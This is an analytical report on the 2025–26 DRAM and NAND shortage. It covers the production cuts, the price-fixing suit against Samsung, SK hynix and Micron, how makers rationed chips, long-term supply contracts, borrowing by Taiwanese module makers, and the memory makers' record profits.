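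The controls also discouraged sales of used equipment. When a large maker upgrades its lines, it normally sells the old machines to smaller producers, which use them to make cheaper chips. Contrary Research reports that Korean companies instead put working machines into storage because they feared American retaliation if the equipment reached firms with links to China. This probably affected older types such as DDR4 most, since smaller producers would have used the machines to make them.

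### The cuts of 2022–23

SK hynix and Micron announced production cuts about three weeks apart in late 2022, during the slump. Samsung did not follow until 7 April 2023, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). The cuts let the makers reduce their unsold stock, and SK hynix's average DRAM price began to rise that spring.

A maker can restart an idle line within months, so the production cuts explain little about chip supply three years later. The investment cuts had a longer effect. SK hynix said in October 2022 that it would reduce its 2023 investment by more than half. To produce wafers in 2026, a fab that takes three to four years to build had to break ground in 2022 or 2023, when makers had the least money and the least reason to build.

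They also remembered earlier booms. Patel and colleagues describe how Windows PCs caused a DRAM shortage in 1993, when the memory in an average PC rose from 1 or 2 MB to between 4 and 8 MB. Makers in Japan and South Korea expanded aggressively, and the industry announced about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996. Prices then fell by more than 60%. About 20 companies made DRAM in significant quantities at the time, and only three or four do now.

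New fabs make a glut worse. Most of their cost is already sunk when prices fall, so owners do better to keep running them as long as each chip sells for more than the cash cost of making it. Makers expanded again in the 2017–18 boom, and another slump followed. Patel and colleagues think that slump made makers more cautious during the pandemic, when they mostly improved existing fabs instead of building new ones.

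### The strike planned at Samsung

Factories had so little spare capacity that even a short stoppage could worsen the shortage. Workers at Samsung planned a strike from 21 May to 7 June 2026, which by one estimate could cut DRAM supply by 3 to 4%.

The projected 3 to 4% loss from the strike has to mean a share of one quarter's supply rather than a year's. Contrary Research put Samsung's capacity in February at about 680,000 wafers a month, roughly 30% of the world total of 2.25 million implied by press reports about OpenAI's plans. If Samsung had made no DRAM for 18 days, the world would have lost about 6% of a quarter's output but only 1.5% of a year's. To cut a quarter's output by 3 to 4%, the strike would therefore have had to stop half to two thirds of Samsung's production.

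The plan to strike does not seem to have changed contract prices much, since prices rose in the second quarter by close to what TrendForce had forecast in March. Most of the increase since the summer of 2025 had come before the strike was due to begin.

### Did OpenAI buy more memory than it needed?

In February 2026 Contrary Research asked whether the shortage was intentional. Its suspicion fell on OpenAI rather than on the memory makers, which it thought had every incentive to expand. The argument has four steps:

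1. OpenAI has contracted for 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year.
2. Its planned 10-gigawatt Stargate data centers need only about 3 million wafers.
3. Buying so much more than it needs would leave less memory for phones and PCs, which could otherwise run AI models themselves.
4. OpenAI may therefore be buying memory to protect its business of selling access to models in the cloud.

The second step contains an arithmetic error. Contrary Research calculates that the data centers would hold 3 million Nvidia boards, each with two GPUs, and that the memory on each board takes half a wafer. That comes to 1.5 million wafers, but Contrary Research gets 3 million because it multiplies the half wafer by the number of GPUs instead of the number of boards. With the correct total, OpenAI would need only 14% of the 10.8 million wafers, so the apparent excess is larger.

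The first step of the argument is wrong, though, because OpenAI had signed only non-binding letters of intent. Samsung and SK hynix together could process about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026, so supplying OpenAI with 900,000 a month would have taken 69% of their combined capacity. They could not have done that while also supplying Nvidia, the other cloud companies and Samsung's own phones.

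The motive is also speculative. Contrary Research itself notes that even the smallest language models need about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, while iPhones have had between 3 and 12 GB of memory. Compression reduces the memory a model needs, but a phone still cannot run one close to the size of OpenAI's best. Cloud companies were short of computing capacity in 2026, so an AI company that obtained extra memory had an obvious use for it.

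### The price-fixing case

On 25 June 2026, 14 consumers and three small PC businesses sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in the federal court for the Northern District of California, accusing them of fixing DRAM prices. The case is *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a device containing conventional DRAM, and they are asking for three times their losses and an order to stop the alleged conduct, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*.

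Their argument can be set out as four claims:

1. The three companies control supply. They had over 91% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and new competitors would need tens of billions of dollars, years of construction and decades of accumulated know-how. Export controls hold back the Chinese makers.
2. They acted alike. All three cut production in 2022–23, shifted capacity to HBM and announced in the same quarter of 2025 that they would wind down DDR4.
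3. A company acting alone would have done the opposite. When prices rise so fast, at least one maker should expand to win customers from the others, as VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers’ attempt to dismiss lawsuit* explains.
4. The companies must therefore have agreed to hold back.

The first claim is largely correct, and the export controls strengthen it. The second is broadly correct, but the complaint overstates how far supply fell. The plaintiffs, quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026), allege that each company "cut conventional DRAM supply further" as prices rose. That is true of DDR4, but the total supply of conventional DRAM was still growing in 2026.

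LitNews reports the complaint's figure for the price rise as 697% over 18 months, whereas Tom's Hardware reported roughly 700% over four years. The surge began almost three years after the first production cuts, so the cuts alone do not explain it well.

The third claim is the hardest to assess, because a company with a large share of the market can lose money by expanding, even if it has no agreement with its competitors. Suppose a maker sells 30 of the 100 units on the market at $10 each and takes in $300. It then builds a fab and sells three more units. If the extra supply lowers the market price by 10%, the maker sells 33 units at $9 and takes in $297, which is $3 less than before, and it has also paid for the fab.

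In this example, expansion is profitable if the price falls by less than about 9% and the extra revenue covers the cost of the fab. In a brief quoted by Freedom Bunker, the plaintiffs argue that expansion would have been profitable, and that the makers gave up hundreds of millions of dollars a year, perhaps billions, by not expanding. But nobody could have known whether it would be profitable when makers had to start building a fab for 2026.

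The makers can also point to their investment since prices rose. Micron raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year ending in August 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion in December, and then to more than $25 billion in March. It expected to increase spending by over $10 billion the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). This spending is evidence against the claim that the companies were keeping total supply down. It is weaker evidence against the charge that they left the market short of ordinary DRAM, since much of the new DRAM investment was for HBM.

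When an analyst asked Micron in December why it was not adding clean rooms more aggressively, the company answered that they took time to build and that it would keep supply growth in line with demand. A company can lawfully adopt that policy on its own, but agreeing on it with competitors would be illegal.

### Acting alike and agreeing to

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It does not prohibit companies from watching each other and making the same choice, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. If a petrol station raises its price and the one across the road follows an hour later, the owners have not necessarily agreed on anything. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement have to allege "plus factors", facts that are hard to explain unless the companies coordinated.

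Two earlier cases against DRAM makers show the difference between legal and illegal conduct. The first ended in guilty pleas. According to the US Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), prosecutors charged that between April 1999 and June 2002, Samsung met and talked with competitors, agreed on prices for customers such as Dell and Apple, quoted those prices, and exchanged sales information to check that everyone was keeping to them.

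Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida also pleaded guilty. By the end of 2006, the investigation had led to charges against four companies and 18 people, and to more than $730 million in fines, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Korean Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). Micron admitted taking part but avoided prosecution because it was the first to cooperate. One of its sales managers pleaded guilty to obstruction after withholding and altering documents.

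In the second case, buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in 2018 over an increase in DRAM prices that had begun in 2016. The buyers had no evidence of secret meetings or agreed prices. They argued instead that Samsung had reduced its output in the third quarter of 2016 and the other two had followed in the next quarter. They also cited eight "plus factors", which are circumstances that can suggest companies colluded. A district court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal.

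Writing for the appeals court in *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd*, Bencivengo (2022) reasoned that the smaller companies could have independently followed the market leader, because cutting output to stop prices falling was profitable for all three. She would have expected the companies' comments to investors about limiting supply even if there had been no conspiracy. Of the eight "plus factors", only the old convictions helped the buyers, and those were not enough.

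The new case resembles the second one much more than the first. Vickers (2026) reported in September, in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*, that the companies called it "a repackaged version of the conspiracy" that the appeals court had rejected. One difference is that in 2022 the two smaller companies made cuts first, at the risk of losing customers to Samsung, which followed about four and a half months later. In 2016 Micron's chief executive had called it "foolish" to be the first to cut, so the plaintiffs can ask what had changed. One innocent explanation is that losses in the slump left the two smaller companies with little choice.

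### The ruling of November 2026

On 14 November 2026, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the new case. The companies had argued that competitors in a concentrated market naturally watch each other like hawks. Wise replied that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The table, based on LitNews' account, summarizes her view of the main allegations.

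| Allegation | Judge's view |
|---|---|
| Production cuts in 2022–23 | Parallel conduct, despite Samsung's delay |
| Shift to HBM | Not enough alone, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
| Long-term contracts for HBM, but refusals for major buyers of conventional DRAM | Suggests an agreement |
| No meaningful expansion of conventional DRAM; delayed or halted fabs | Suggests an agreement |
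| Decisions to leave DDR4 within the same quarter | Suggests an agreement |
| Closure of Micron's Crucial brand | Suggests an agreement |
| Nearly identical questions to customers in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| Statements to investors; meetings at trade conferences | No weight, or not relied on |
| Only three large suppliers | Neutral |

At this stage a judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they make an agreement plausible. The companies said they left DDR4 because of Chinese competition, but Wise gave that explanation no weight because it was not in the complaint. The ruling lets the plaintiffs look for evidence, but is not itself evidence of collusion.

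Several of these allegations look weaker given what happened in the market. A seller that expects prices to rise has its own reasons to refuse a long-term contract, and not all of the refusals lasted. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 long-term agreements with data center, consumer and car customers, according to Freedom Bunker. Closing Crucial removed a retail brand but did not reduce the world's supply of memory, because Micron could sell the same chips to other customers.

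The questions to customers are harder to explain innocently. All three companies allegedly began asking them in January 2026, which the companies attributed to AI demand. Wise objected that the AI boom had started years earlier. But the general shortage became acute only in late 2025, and makers then had good reason to look for hoarding and duplicate orders. That would explain three companies asking about the same subject in the same month, but not nearly identical wording. They might have copied the questions from a shared customer or written them together.

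The companies' internal messages could show which. The 2018 case never reached discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, but the new case now can. The companies have until 7 December to answer the complaint, and the court has set the first case management conference for 12 January 2027.

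## How scarce chips were rationed, and why Taiwanese module makers borrowed

In the spring of 2026, memory makers had to divide too few chips among their customers, which the industry calls allocation. They mostly chose by product and customer rather than giving every customer the same fraction of its order, which is the simplest method but rewards companies that order more than they need. They also increasingly asked buyers to commit money in advance.

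### Who got chips first

TrendForce's survey for the second quarter, which EMSNow reprinted, found that DRAM makers gave priority to server memory because it earned more, while they cut shipments to PC makers and module makers. PC makers that received too little had to buy the rest at higher prices from memory makers or module makers. A PC maker's last resort could therefore be a module maker that was itself short of chips.

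NAND makers favoured data center SSDs in much the same way. They kept PC SSDs scarce to hold prices up, according to TrendForce. Phone storage shares production capacity with data center SSDs but earned much less, which is why phone makers faced such a large shortfall in the spring. NAND makers gave the lowest priority to wafers for module makers, which use them in products such as memory cards and USB drives.

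Even the best-served customers did not get everything they ordered. In the last quarter of 2025, some large cloud companies accepted DRAM price rises of up to 50% but could still expect at most 70% of their orders to arrive on time, according to DIGITIMES figures in CNews' *Крупные производители микросхем заставляют облачных и GPU-гигантов перейти на долгосрочные контракты* (2026). In October 2026, Adata's chairman, Simon Chen, estimated that large cloud companies were getting about 70% of the memory they wanted, and PC and phone brands only about 50%, according to UDN's *威剛財報／第3季EPS 38.69元創新高*. Adata holds a large stock of chips and gains if customers expect scarcity, but his estimates are close to Micron's range of half to two thirds.

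| Customer | Treatment in spring 2026 | Share of orders filled, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | First call on server DRAM and data center SSDs | At most 70% in late 2025; about 70% in October 2026 |
| PC and phone brands | Smaller DRAM shipments for PCs; large shortfall in phone storage | About 50% in October 2026 |
| Module makers | Smaller DRAM shipments; last in line for NAND wafers | No figure |

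Cloud companies made up part of the shortfall elsewhere. Chen said in March that some had approached Adata about long-term supply, which he called "a rare occurrence", Tom's Hardware reported. Micron told analysts in June that customers were also increasing the memory in each server more slowly so that they could install more servers, according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

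Profit does not fully explain this order of priority. In the quarter that Micron reported in June, its phone and PC unit had a gross margin of 87%, against 83% for the unit that serves hyperscalers. Yet the phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, while the hyperscaler unit shipped more. Each unit sells a mix of products, so some server modules may have earned more than anything sold for phones, despite the lower average. But Micron also had reasons beyond one quarter's margin to favour data center customers. They bought in large volumes, their needs were growing, and some were ready to sign for five years.

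### From quarterly deals to five-year agreements

Memory makers began refusing long contracts when prices first rose steeply (van Gerven, 2026, *Memory makers lock in long-term memory deals as supply crunch drags on*). By April 2026 they had changed their minds. Sadana said Micron was discussing five-year agreements with several customers, and Samsung was considering three- to five-year terms instead of quarterly or annual ones. CNews reported that Samsung and SK hynix wanted contracts of three to five years with cloud companies and three years with GPU designers. At that stage the new terms applied only to HBM.

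Chipmakers wanted long agreements because fabs take years to build. A company that breaks ground in 2026 will sell the new fab's first chips around 2029 or 2030, and in past cycles prices had often collapsed by the time new fabs opened. A customer that promises to buy those chips takes on some of the risk, and one that pays in advance also helps finance the fab.

Micron's long-term agreements used to cover only a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pricing, profit and cycles*. An industry source quoted there called agreements signed during the 2017 shortage even less binding than memorandums of understanding. The new agreements usually set a minimum volume and require a deposit or prepayment.

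Micron has disclosed more about its contracts than its rivals have. It calls them strategic customer agreements, and the 16 it had signed by June had these terms:

| Term | Micron's first 16 agreements |
|---|---|
| Customers | Four very large, three medium-sized and nine smaller ones from the car industry |
| Length | Usually from 2026 to the end of 2030; generally three years for car companies |
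| Volume | About 20% of Micron's DRAM and a third of its NAND over the period |
| Price | In the largest, generally a floor and a ceiling; in several others, a fixed price or the market price |
| Minimum revenue | About $100 billion from 14 of the 16 |
| Deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion, of which about $18 billion in cash |

The agreements are "take-or-pay", so a customer that commits to 1,000 crates but needs only 600 still has to pay for 1,000. Micron will return the deposits, mostly in the second half of the term, so until then they work like a loan from the customer. The minimum of $100 billion comes to about $22 billion a year, which is modest for a company that had just taken in $41.5 billion in one quarter. Micron expected to earn more than the minimum, and to eventually have such agreements cover at least half of its revenue.

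For existing products, the ceiling in the largest agreements is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The floor is confidential, but Micron said that prices at that level would give it a gross margin well above the best quarter of any earlier cycle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, put that earlier peak in the low 60s. Micron's production costs in the quarter were about 15% of its revenue. If prices fell by half and costs stayed the same, costs would be 30% of revenue and the margin 70%. A 60% fall would bring the margin to about 62%. The floor may therefore be around half of the ceiling, so the price could still vary widely. Micron said that several contracts had neither a floor nor a ceiling, although Lichtenberg wrote that every contract had both.

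Samsung and SK hynix described similar plans at the end of July, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*. Samsung intended to commit 60 to 70% of its memory capacity. Its contracts last five years and can be extended by a year at each annual review. It had signed with five large data center customers, which the Korean industry took to be Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (2026), an iNews24 article. SK hynix had finished talks with about ten customers. Its prices follow the market, so those customers have secured chips without knowing what they will pay.

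Some buyers also invested in a supplier. UDN reported that in the spring, Kioxia, Sandisk, the SK hynix group and the network equipment maker Cisco together paid NT$78.7 billion for new shares in Nanya, the Taiwanese DRAM maker, partly to strengthen their supply relationships with it.

These contracts have not yet been tested in a slump. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* pointed out in November that if prices plunge, a customer may save money by leaving, even after paying a penalty. Micron's deposits and commitments equal roughly a fifth of the minimum revenue. If a customer lost only its deposit by leaving, it would save money once the market price had fallen more than about 22% below the floor. The take-or-pay clause should make leaving much more expensive, provided Micron is willing to enforce it against its largest customers. Park Joon-young, an analyst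 at Hanwha Investment & Securities, expected most customers to stay anyway, because those that left could face worse terms in the next shortage.

### Buyers who could not commit

In his May interview with India's Economic Times, Sadana warned that Indian buyers were giving indications of demand rather than commitments. A buyer that only indicates demand loses no money if its plans change. A memory maker that reserves chips for such a buyer may have to turn away a customer that has paid a deposit, and the buyer may then no longer want the chips. Sadana was negotiating five-year agreements at the time and had an interest in getting buyers to sign, but his warning was consistent with how Micron was dividing its supply.

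Committing is difficult for a small device maker, which may not know how many phones it will sell next year, let alone in 2030, and may have no cash for a deposit. Still, nine of Micron's first 16 agreements were with smaller companies in the car industry. Car suppliers may find it easier to commit because a car model usually stays in production for years.

The more chips makers promise in advance, the more a shortfall hurts their other customers. Suppose a maker produces 100 units and has promised 50. If output falls by 5 and it keeps its promises, the other customers get 45 instead of 50, a loss of 10%. If it had promised 70, they would get 25 instead of 30, a loss of 17%. In July, industry experts estimated that long-term agreements covered 40 to 50% of shipments at Samsung and SK hynix. Korea JoongAng Daily noted that phone and PC makers could compete for the rest and drive spot prices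 higher.

Module makers were in a weak position even with long-term contracts. Adata told investors that its agreements with memory makers fixed only the quantity and left the price for later talks, according to UDN's *威剛看好記憶體需求成長充實資金*. It had no price ceiling like the one Micron gave its largest customers. To lock in the current price, it had to buy chips immediately and store them, which required cash.

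### The NT$28 billion

By mid-May 2026, seven Taiwanese module makers had raised or planned to raise more than NT$28 billion (about $880 million), Taiwan's Commercial Times reported. UDN gave the breakdown by company on 17 May. The figures are in billions of Taiwan dollars.

| Company | Convertible bonds | Bank loans | Total | Status in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adata | 2 | 12 | 14 | Completed |
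| GoldKey | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | Completed |
| Team Group | 2 | – | 2 | Completed |
| Apacer | 1 | – | 1 | Completed |
| Innodisk | 3 | – | 3 | Planned |
| Transcend | 3 | – | 3 | Planned |
| Silicon Power | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | Planned |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 28 | 21.5 completed, 6.5 planned |

Adata also planned to sell 30 million new shares privately, equal to about 9% of its existing shares. Tom's Hardware counted this sale as part of the NT$28 billion, but the bonds and loans already add up to that amount, so the proceeds would be additional. GoldKey's loan may not have been final in May. *凌航36億元聯貸案簽約* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in July that the company had signed a three-year loan of NT$3.6 billion from a syndicate of banks. This could be the same loan with a larger limit.

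Nearly half of the money was to come from convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. *AI缺料浪潮下的記憶體籌資賽* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese investment weekly, compares them with the alternatives. Bank loans require collateral and cost more when interest rates rise. Money raised by selling new shares never has to be repaid, but the sale immediately reduces the existing owners' stake. A convertible bond postpones that dilution, and it usually carries a very low interest rate because the buyer hopes to profit from the shares.

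Phison, which designs SSD controllers and sells storage products, got even better terms in May. It raised $800 million from five-year convertible bonds that paid no interest, and said it would use the money to buy materials in foreign currency. It also borrowed $400 million from banks, partly to cover advance payments for goods, according to people quoted in Chuang's *AI boom fuels record US$14.5 bil in Taiwan tech firm borrowing*. Phison was not one of the seven companies in the Commercial Times report, but it raised more than all of them combined.

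Some English-language versions of the story contained mistakes. Notebookcheck's *Adata, TeamGroup and Micron raise $880M for NAND and DRAM* listed Micron among the borrowers and called it a Taiwan-based assembler of memory sticks. Micron is an American chip maker and had $30 billion in cash and investments at the end of that quarter. TechSpot's 19 May correction to its own article covered price trends and revenue growth but did not mention Micron. TechSpot also cautioned about translated reports of triple-digit monthly growth at Team Group. Tom's Hardware had reported that Team Group's March revenue was 326% higher than February's, which may be a mistranslation of a comparison with March 2025.

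### Why companies with record sales needed cash

The borrowers were very profitable. Adata's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 more than doubled from a year earlier to NT$26.1 billion, and its operating profit rose from NT$421 million to NT$12.28 billion, according to Club386's *ADATA’s profit jumps by over 2,800% compared to last year*. But at the end of February it held NT$30 billion worth of chips, more than its revenue for the whole quarter, and it wanted over NT$35 billion worth by the end of March. Adding NT$5 billion of stock in one month would cost more than its average monthly operating profit of about NT$4.1 billion.

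A simplified example shows how a company can make a record profit and run out of cash at the same time. Suppose a module maker sells 100 chips a month and keeps 300 in stock, enough for three months. It pays $10 for each chip on delivery, sells it in a module for $11, and receives the customer's money two months later. It has no other costs. Then the price of a chip doubles to $20 and stays there. The company immediately raises its module price to $21 and keeps buying 100 chips a month.

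| | Before | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received from customers | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Paid for 100 new chips | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Change in cash | +$100 | –$900 | –$900 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Profit | $100 | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,100 | $100 |

Over the first three months the company makes a profit of $3,300 instead of the usual $300, because it is selling chips it bought for $10 at a price based on their new cost of $20. Yet it has $1,700 less cash, because its stock now costs $6,000 instead of $3,000 and customers owe it another $2,000. Without savings, the company has to borrow to keep selling the same number of chips.

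Prepayment and larger stocks both widen the gap. If the memory maker asks for payment a month before delivery, the module maker has to find a one-time extra $2,000. To go from three months' supply to six at the new price, it needs a further $6,000, almost twice the profit it has just made.

### What a fall in prices would cost

At the end of month 3, the company in the example owns 300 chips that cost $20 each. The table shows how much it gains or loses on them if the price moves again, and what the gain or loss would be if it had borrowed to buy twice as many.

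| New price | Three months' stock (cost $6,000) | Six months' stock (cost $12,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $26, up 30% | +$1,800 | +$3,600 |
| $14, down 30% | –$1,800 | –$3,600 |
| $8, down 60% | –$3,600 | –$7,200 |

Under accounting rules, a module maker records a gain on its chips only as it sells them, but it must record a loss, called a write-down, as soon as they are worth less than it paid. Selling the chips then brings in less than the company borrowed to buy them.

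With three months' stock, a 30% fall in prices costs the company $1,800, or 18 months of its normal profit. It can afford that if it has kept the $3,300 it made while prices were rising. With six months' stock, it loses $3,600, more than the whole gain. A module maker that keeps its usual number of chips runs a fairly modest risk over the full cycle. The danger comes from adding stock when prices are near their peak, and several of these companies were borrowing to do so.

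A 30% fall would not be unusual for this industry. SK hynix's average NAND price dropped around 20% in the first quarter of 2025 alone, and DRAM prices fell more than 60% after the boom of the mid-1990s.

Past slumps give only a rough idea of how much a slump could hurt module makers. Lien's *DRAM module houses gear up for fund raising* reported that Adata and two other Taiwanese module makers had also announced fund-raising plans in April 2007. Two years later, several Taiwanese companies were close to bankruptcy and the island's DRAM makers owed about NT$430 billion, according to Computerwoche's *Taiwan researcher ITRI seeks talks with Taiwan Memory*. But those were chip makers that had borrowed to build factories. A module maker can sell its stock within months, at a loss if necessary, and repay at least part of the loan, while a half-empty fab is much harder to turn into cash. SK hynix's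 loss of 9.1 trillion won in 2023 is also a poor guide, because it includes the cost of running factories through a slump.

### How the module makers had fared by late 2026

The bet paid off while prices kept rising. Team Group and Adata reported record revenue in August while building up stock for 2027 (Han, 2026, *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue*). Adata earned NT$33.6 billion after tax in the first nine months of the year, more than in its previous 25 years combined. UDN's *宜鼎第3季每股大賺93.09元* reported that Innodisk earned NT$9.1 billion in the third quarter, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

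But margins were falling by then. The figures below for Transcend and Apacer come from company results in UDN's *DRAM明年上半年更缺 模組廠惜售因應* and *創見前三季稅後純益269.4億元*. Adata's come from its third-quarter results, as reported by UDN, except for its first-half margin, which is calculated from the nine-month and third-quarter figures.

| Company | Earlier gross margin | Gross margin, third quarter | Profit compared with second quarter |
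|---|---|---|---|
| Adata | about 48% (first half) | 36% | up 21% |
| Transcend | 77% (second quarter) | 57% | down 42% |
| Apacer | 51% (second quarter) | 40% | down 27% per share |

The same thing happens in month 4 of the example, when the company has sold its cheap chips and profit drops back to $100 a month even though the price has not fallen. Price rises had slowed by the third quarter, so the cost of the chips was catching up with the price of the modules. Adata's profit still grew because its revenue rose by 39%, while Transcend's revenue fell by 15%. Module makers in China had a similar quarter. According to *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades* (Hsiao, 2026), several of the largest reported sharp falls in profit from the previous three months.

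Apacer also took a loss in the third quarter, when it had to record a provision against chips it was holding back to sell in the first half of 2027. It expected DRAM to be even scarcer by then.

The others faced their first test when NAND prices fell. Bank of America estimated in UDN's *全球記憶體行情現分歧 美銀示警NAND Flash價格看跌牽動台廠* that spot prices dropped about 20% between mid-to-late October and mid-November, though it still expected DRAM prices to rise. Adata had more than NT$50 billion of inventory in the third quarter, and SSDs made up 25% of its October revenue. If its inventory had the same mix, it held about NT$12.5 billion of NAND, and a 20% fall would reduce the value by NT$2.5 billion, about a sixth of its operating profit for the quarter. The write-down would be smaller if Adata had bought much of the NAND earlier at lower prices. A 30% fall across its whole inventory would reduce the value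 by NT$15 billion, nearly as much as that quarter's operating profit.

Han (2026) reported in *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas* that Adata expected fourth-quarter revenue to dip below the third quarter's as customers adjusted their stocks. The company kept borrowing, and on 24 November it announced a loan of NT$30 billion from nine financial institutions, more than all seven companies had been raising in May. Some of the money will repay older bank debt, and the rest is for working capital. Chen expects DRAM to stay in short supply throughout 2027.

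## Memory makers' profits and Samsung's lead over TSMC

Unlike the module makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make their own chips, so higher memory prices raised their revenue without raising their costs much. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won, about $36 billion. This was more than the profit of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. Two quarters earlier, TSMC had earned more than three times as much as the division.

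### Why a price rise goes almost entirely to profit

Most of a memory maker's costs stay the same whatever its chips sell for. It has already paid for its buildings and machines, and it records their cost as depreciation over the years it uses them. Micron (2026) reported $6.9 billion of depreciation and similar charges for the nine months to 28 May 2026, equal to 29% of its operating costs. Engineers' pay doesn't follow memory prices either. Costs that grow with output, such as silicon and electricity, also stay the same if a factory makes the same number of chips and sells them for more.

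When costs stay fixed and revenue changes, profit rises or falls by a much larger percentage than revenue, an effect called operating leverage. Suppose that each quarter a factory sells 10 million chips at $10 each and has costs of $75 million. The table shows what happens if only the price changes.

| Price of a chip | Revenue | Costs | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
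| $7 | $70 million | $75 million | –$5 million | –7% |
| $10 | $100 million | $75 million | $25 million | 25% |
| $20 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million | 63% |
| $40 | $400 million | $75 million | $325 million | 81% |

Doubling the price from $10 to $20 multiplies the profit by five, while a 30% fall to $7 turns the profit into a loss. This is how SK hynix could lose 9.1 trillion won in 2023 and then earn four times that amount in a single quarter of 2026.

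Micron's accounts look much like the example. Between the spring quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue rose from $9.3 billion to $41.5 billion, while the cost of the chips it sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. Its operating margin rose from 23% to 80%.

The next table shows how much of each company's extra revenue became operating profit. The earlier figures for Samsung come from TelecomLead's *Samsung Electronics Q3 2025 Revenue Rises 15%* (2025), and those for SK hynix from Financial News' *Selling 100 Won, Earning 70... "SK hynix Is Rewriting Corporate History* (2026).

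| Company | Quarters compared | Extra revenue | Extra operating profit | Share that became profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | July–September 2025 and January–March 2026 | 48.6 trillion won | 46.7 trillion won | 96% |
| SK hynix | January–March 2025 and 2026 | 34.9 trillion won | 30.2 trillion won | 86% |
| Micron | March–May 2025 and 2026 | $32.2 billion | $31.1 billion | 97% |

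SK hynix's costs rose by nearly half over the year, from 10.2 trillion won to 15 trillion. One likely reason is that it sold more products such as HBM, which are expensive to make.

Growth rates can make operating leverage look even larger when a company starts with a thin margin. Samsung's chip sales rose 225% from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and its chip profit rose 48-fold, according to TweakTown's *Samsung discloses its Q1 2026 earnings* (2026). That implies a profit of about 1.1 trillion won a year earlier, on sales of 25 trillion. But TrendForce's *Samsung’s DS Division Tops NVIDIA With 65.7% Operating Margin* (2026), citing the Chosun Daily, reports that sales nearly doubled and profit more than tripled in 12 months. Those figures fit a comparison with the previous quarter, so the newspaper probably mixed up the two periods.

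### Results for the first quarter of 2026

Press reports converted Korean results into dollars at different rates. The Korea Times (2026) converted SK hynix's operating profit of 37.61 trillion won to $25.4 billion, while DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix hits 72% operating margin in Q1, doubling profit quarter-on-quarter* (2026) converted it to $27.1 billion. These figures imply rates of about 1,480 and 1,390 won to the dollar, respectively. The table uses 1,480 for both Korean companies, which is close to the rate implied by TweakTown's conversion of Samsung's profit.

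The figures in local currency come from the results that Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC (2026) published in April. TSMC gave its revenue in both Taiwan and US dollars, which implies an exchange rate of NT$31.6 to the US dollar.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | January–March | 81.7 trillion won ($55.2 billion) | 53.7 trillion won ($36.3 billion) | 65.7% |
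| SK hynix | January–March | 52.6 trillion won ($35.5 billion) | 37.6 trillion won ($25.4 billion) | 71.5% |
| Micron | Three months to 26 February | $23.9 billion | $16.1 billion | 67.6% |
| Micron | Three months to 28 May | $41.5 billion | $33.3 billion | 80.4% |
| TSMC | January–March | NT$1,134 billion ($35.9 billion) | NT$659 billion ($20.9 billion) | 58.1% |

Micron has two rows because its fiscal year ends around the start of September, so its quarters run about a month ahead of the calendar. That month matters when prices nearly double in three months. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reports 5x 1Q26 Profit Surge* (2026) puts SK hynix's margin above Micron's 67.6%, but the Micron figure includes December, before the January price rises, and leaves out March. Combining two thirds of Micron's winter quarter with one third of its spring quarter gives a rough January-to-March margin of about 74%,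 slightly higher than SK hynix's.

Operating profit is also a better guide than net profit to how much these companies earned from memory. SK hynix's first-quarter net profit was 40.3 trillion won, more than its operating profit even though net profit is calculated after tax, so it must have had large gains outside its main business. By the third quarter, its net profit was less than half its operating profit.

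Price increases seem to account for nearly all of the growth in Samsung's memory sales, as they did in the DRAM market as a whole. Sales at the chip division rose 86% from the previous quarter, while DRAM and NAND prices rose by nearly 90%, according to TrendForce. Samsung attributed its memory sales mainly to AI demand and its technology, and called price increases "a contributing factor".

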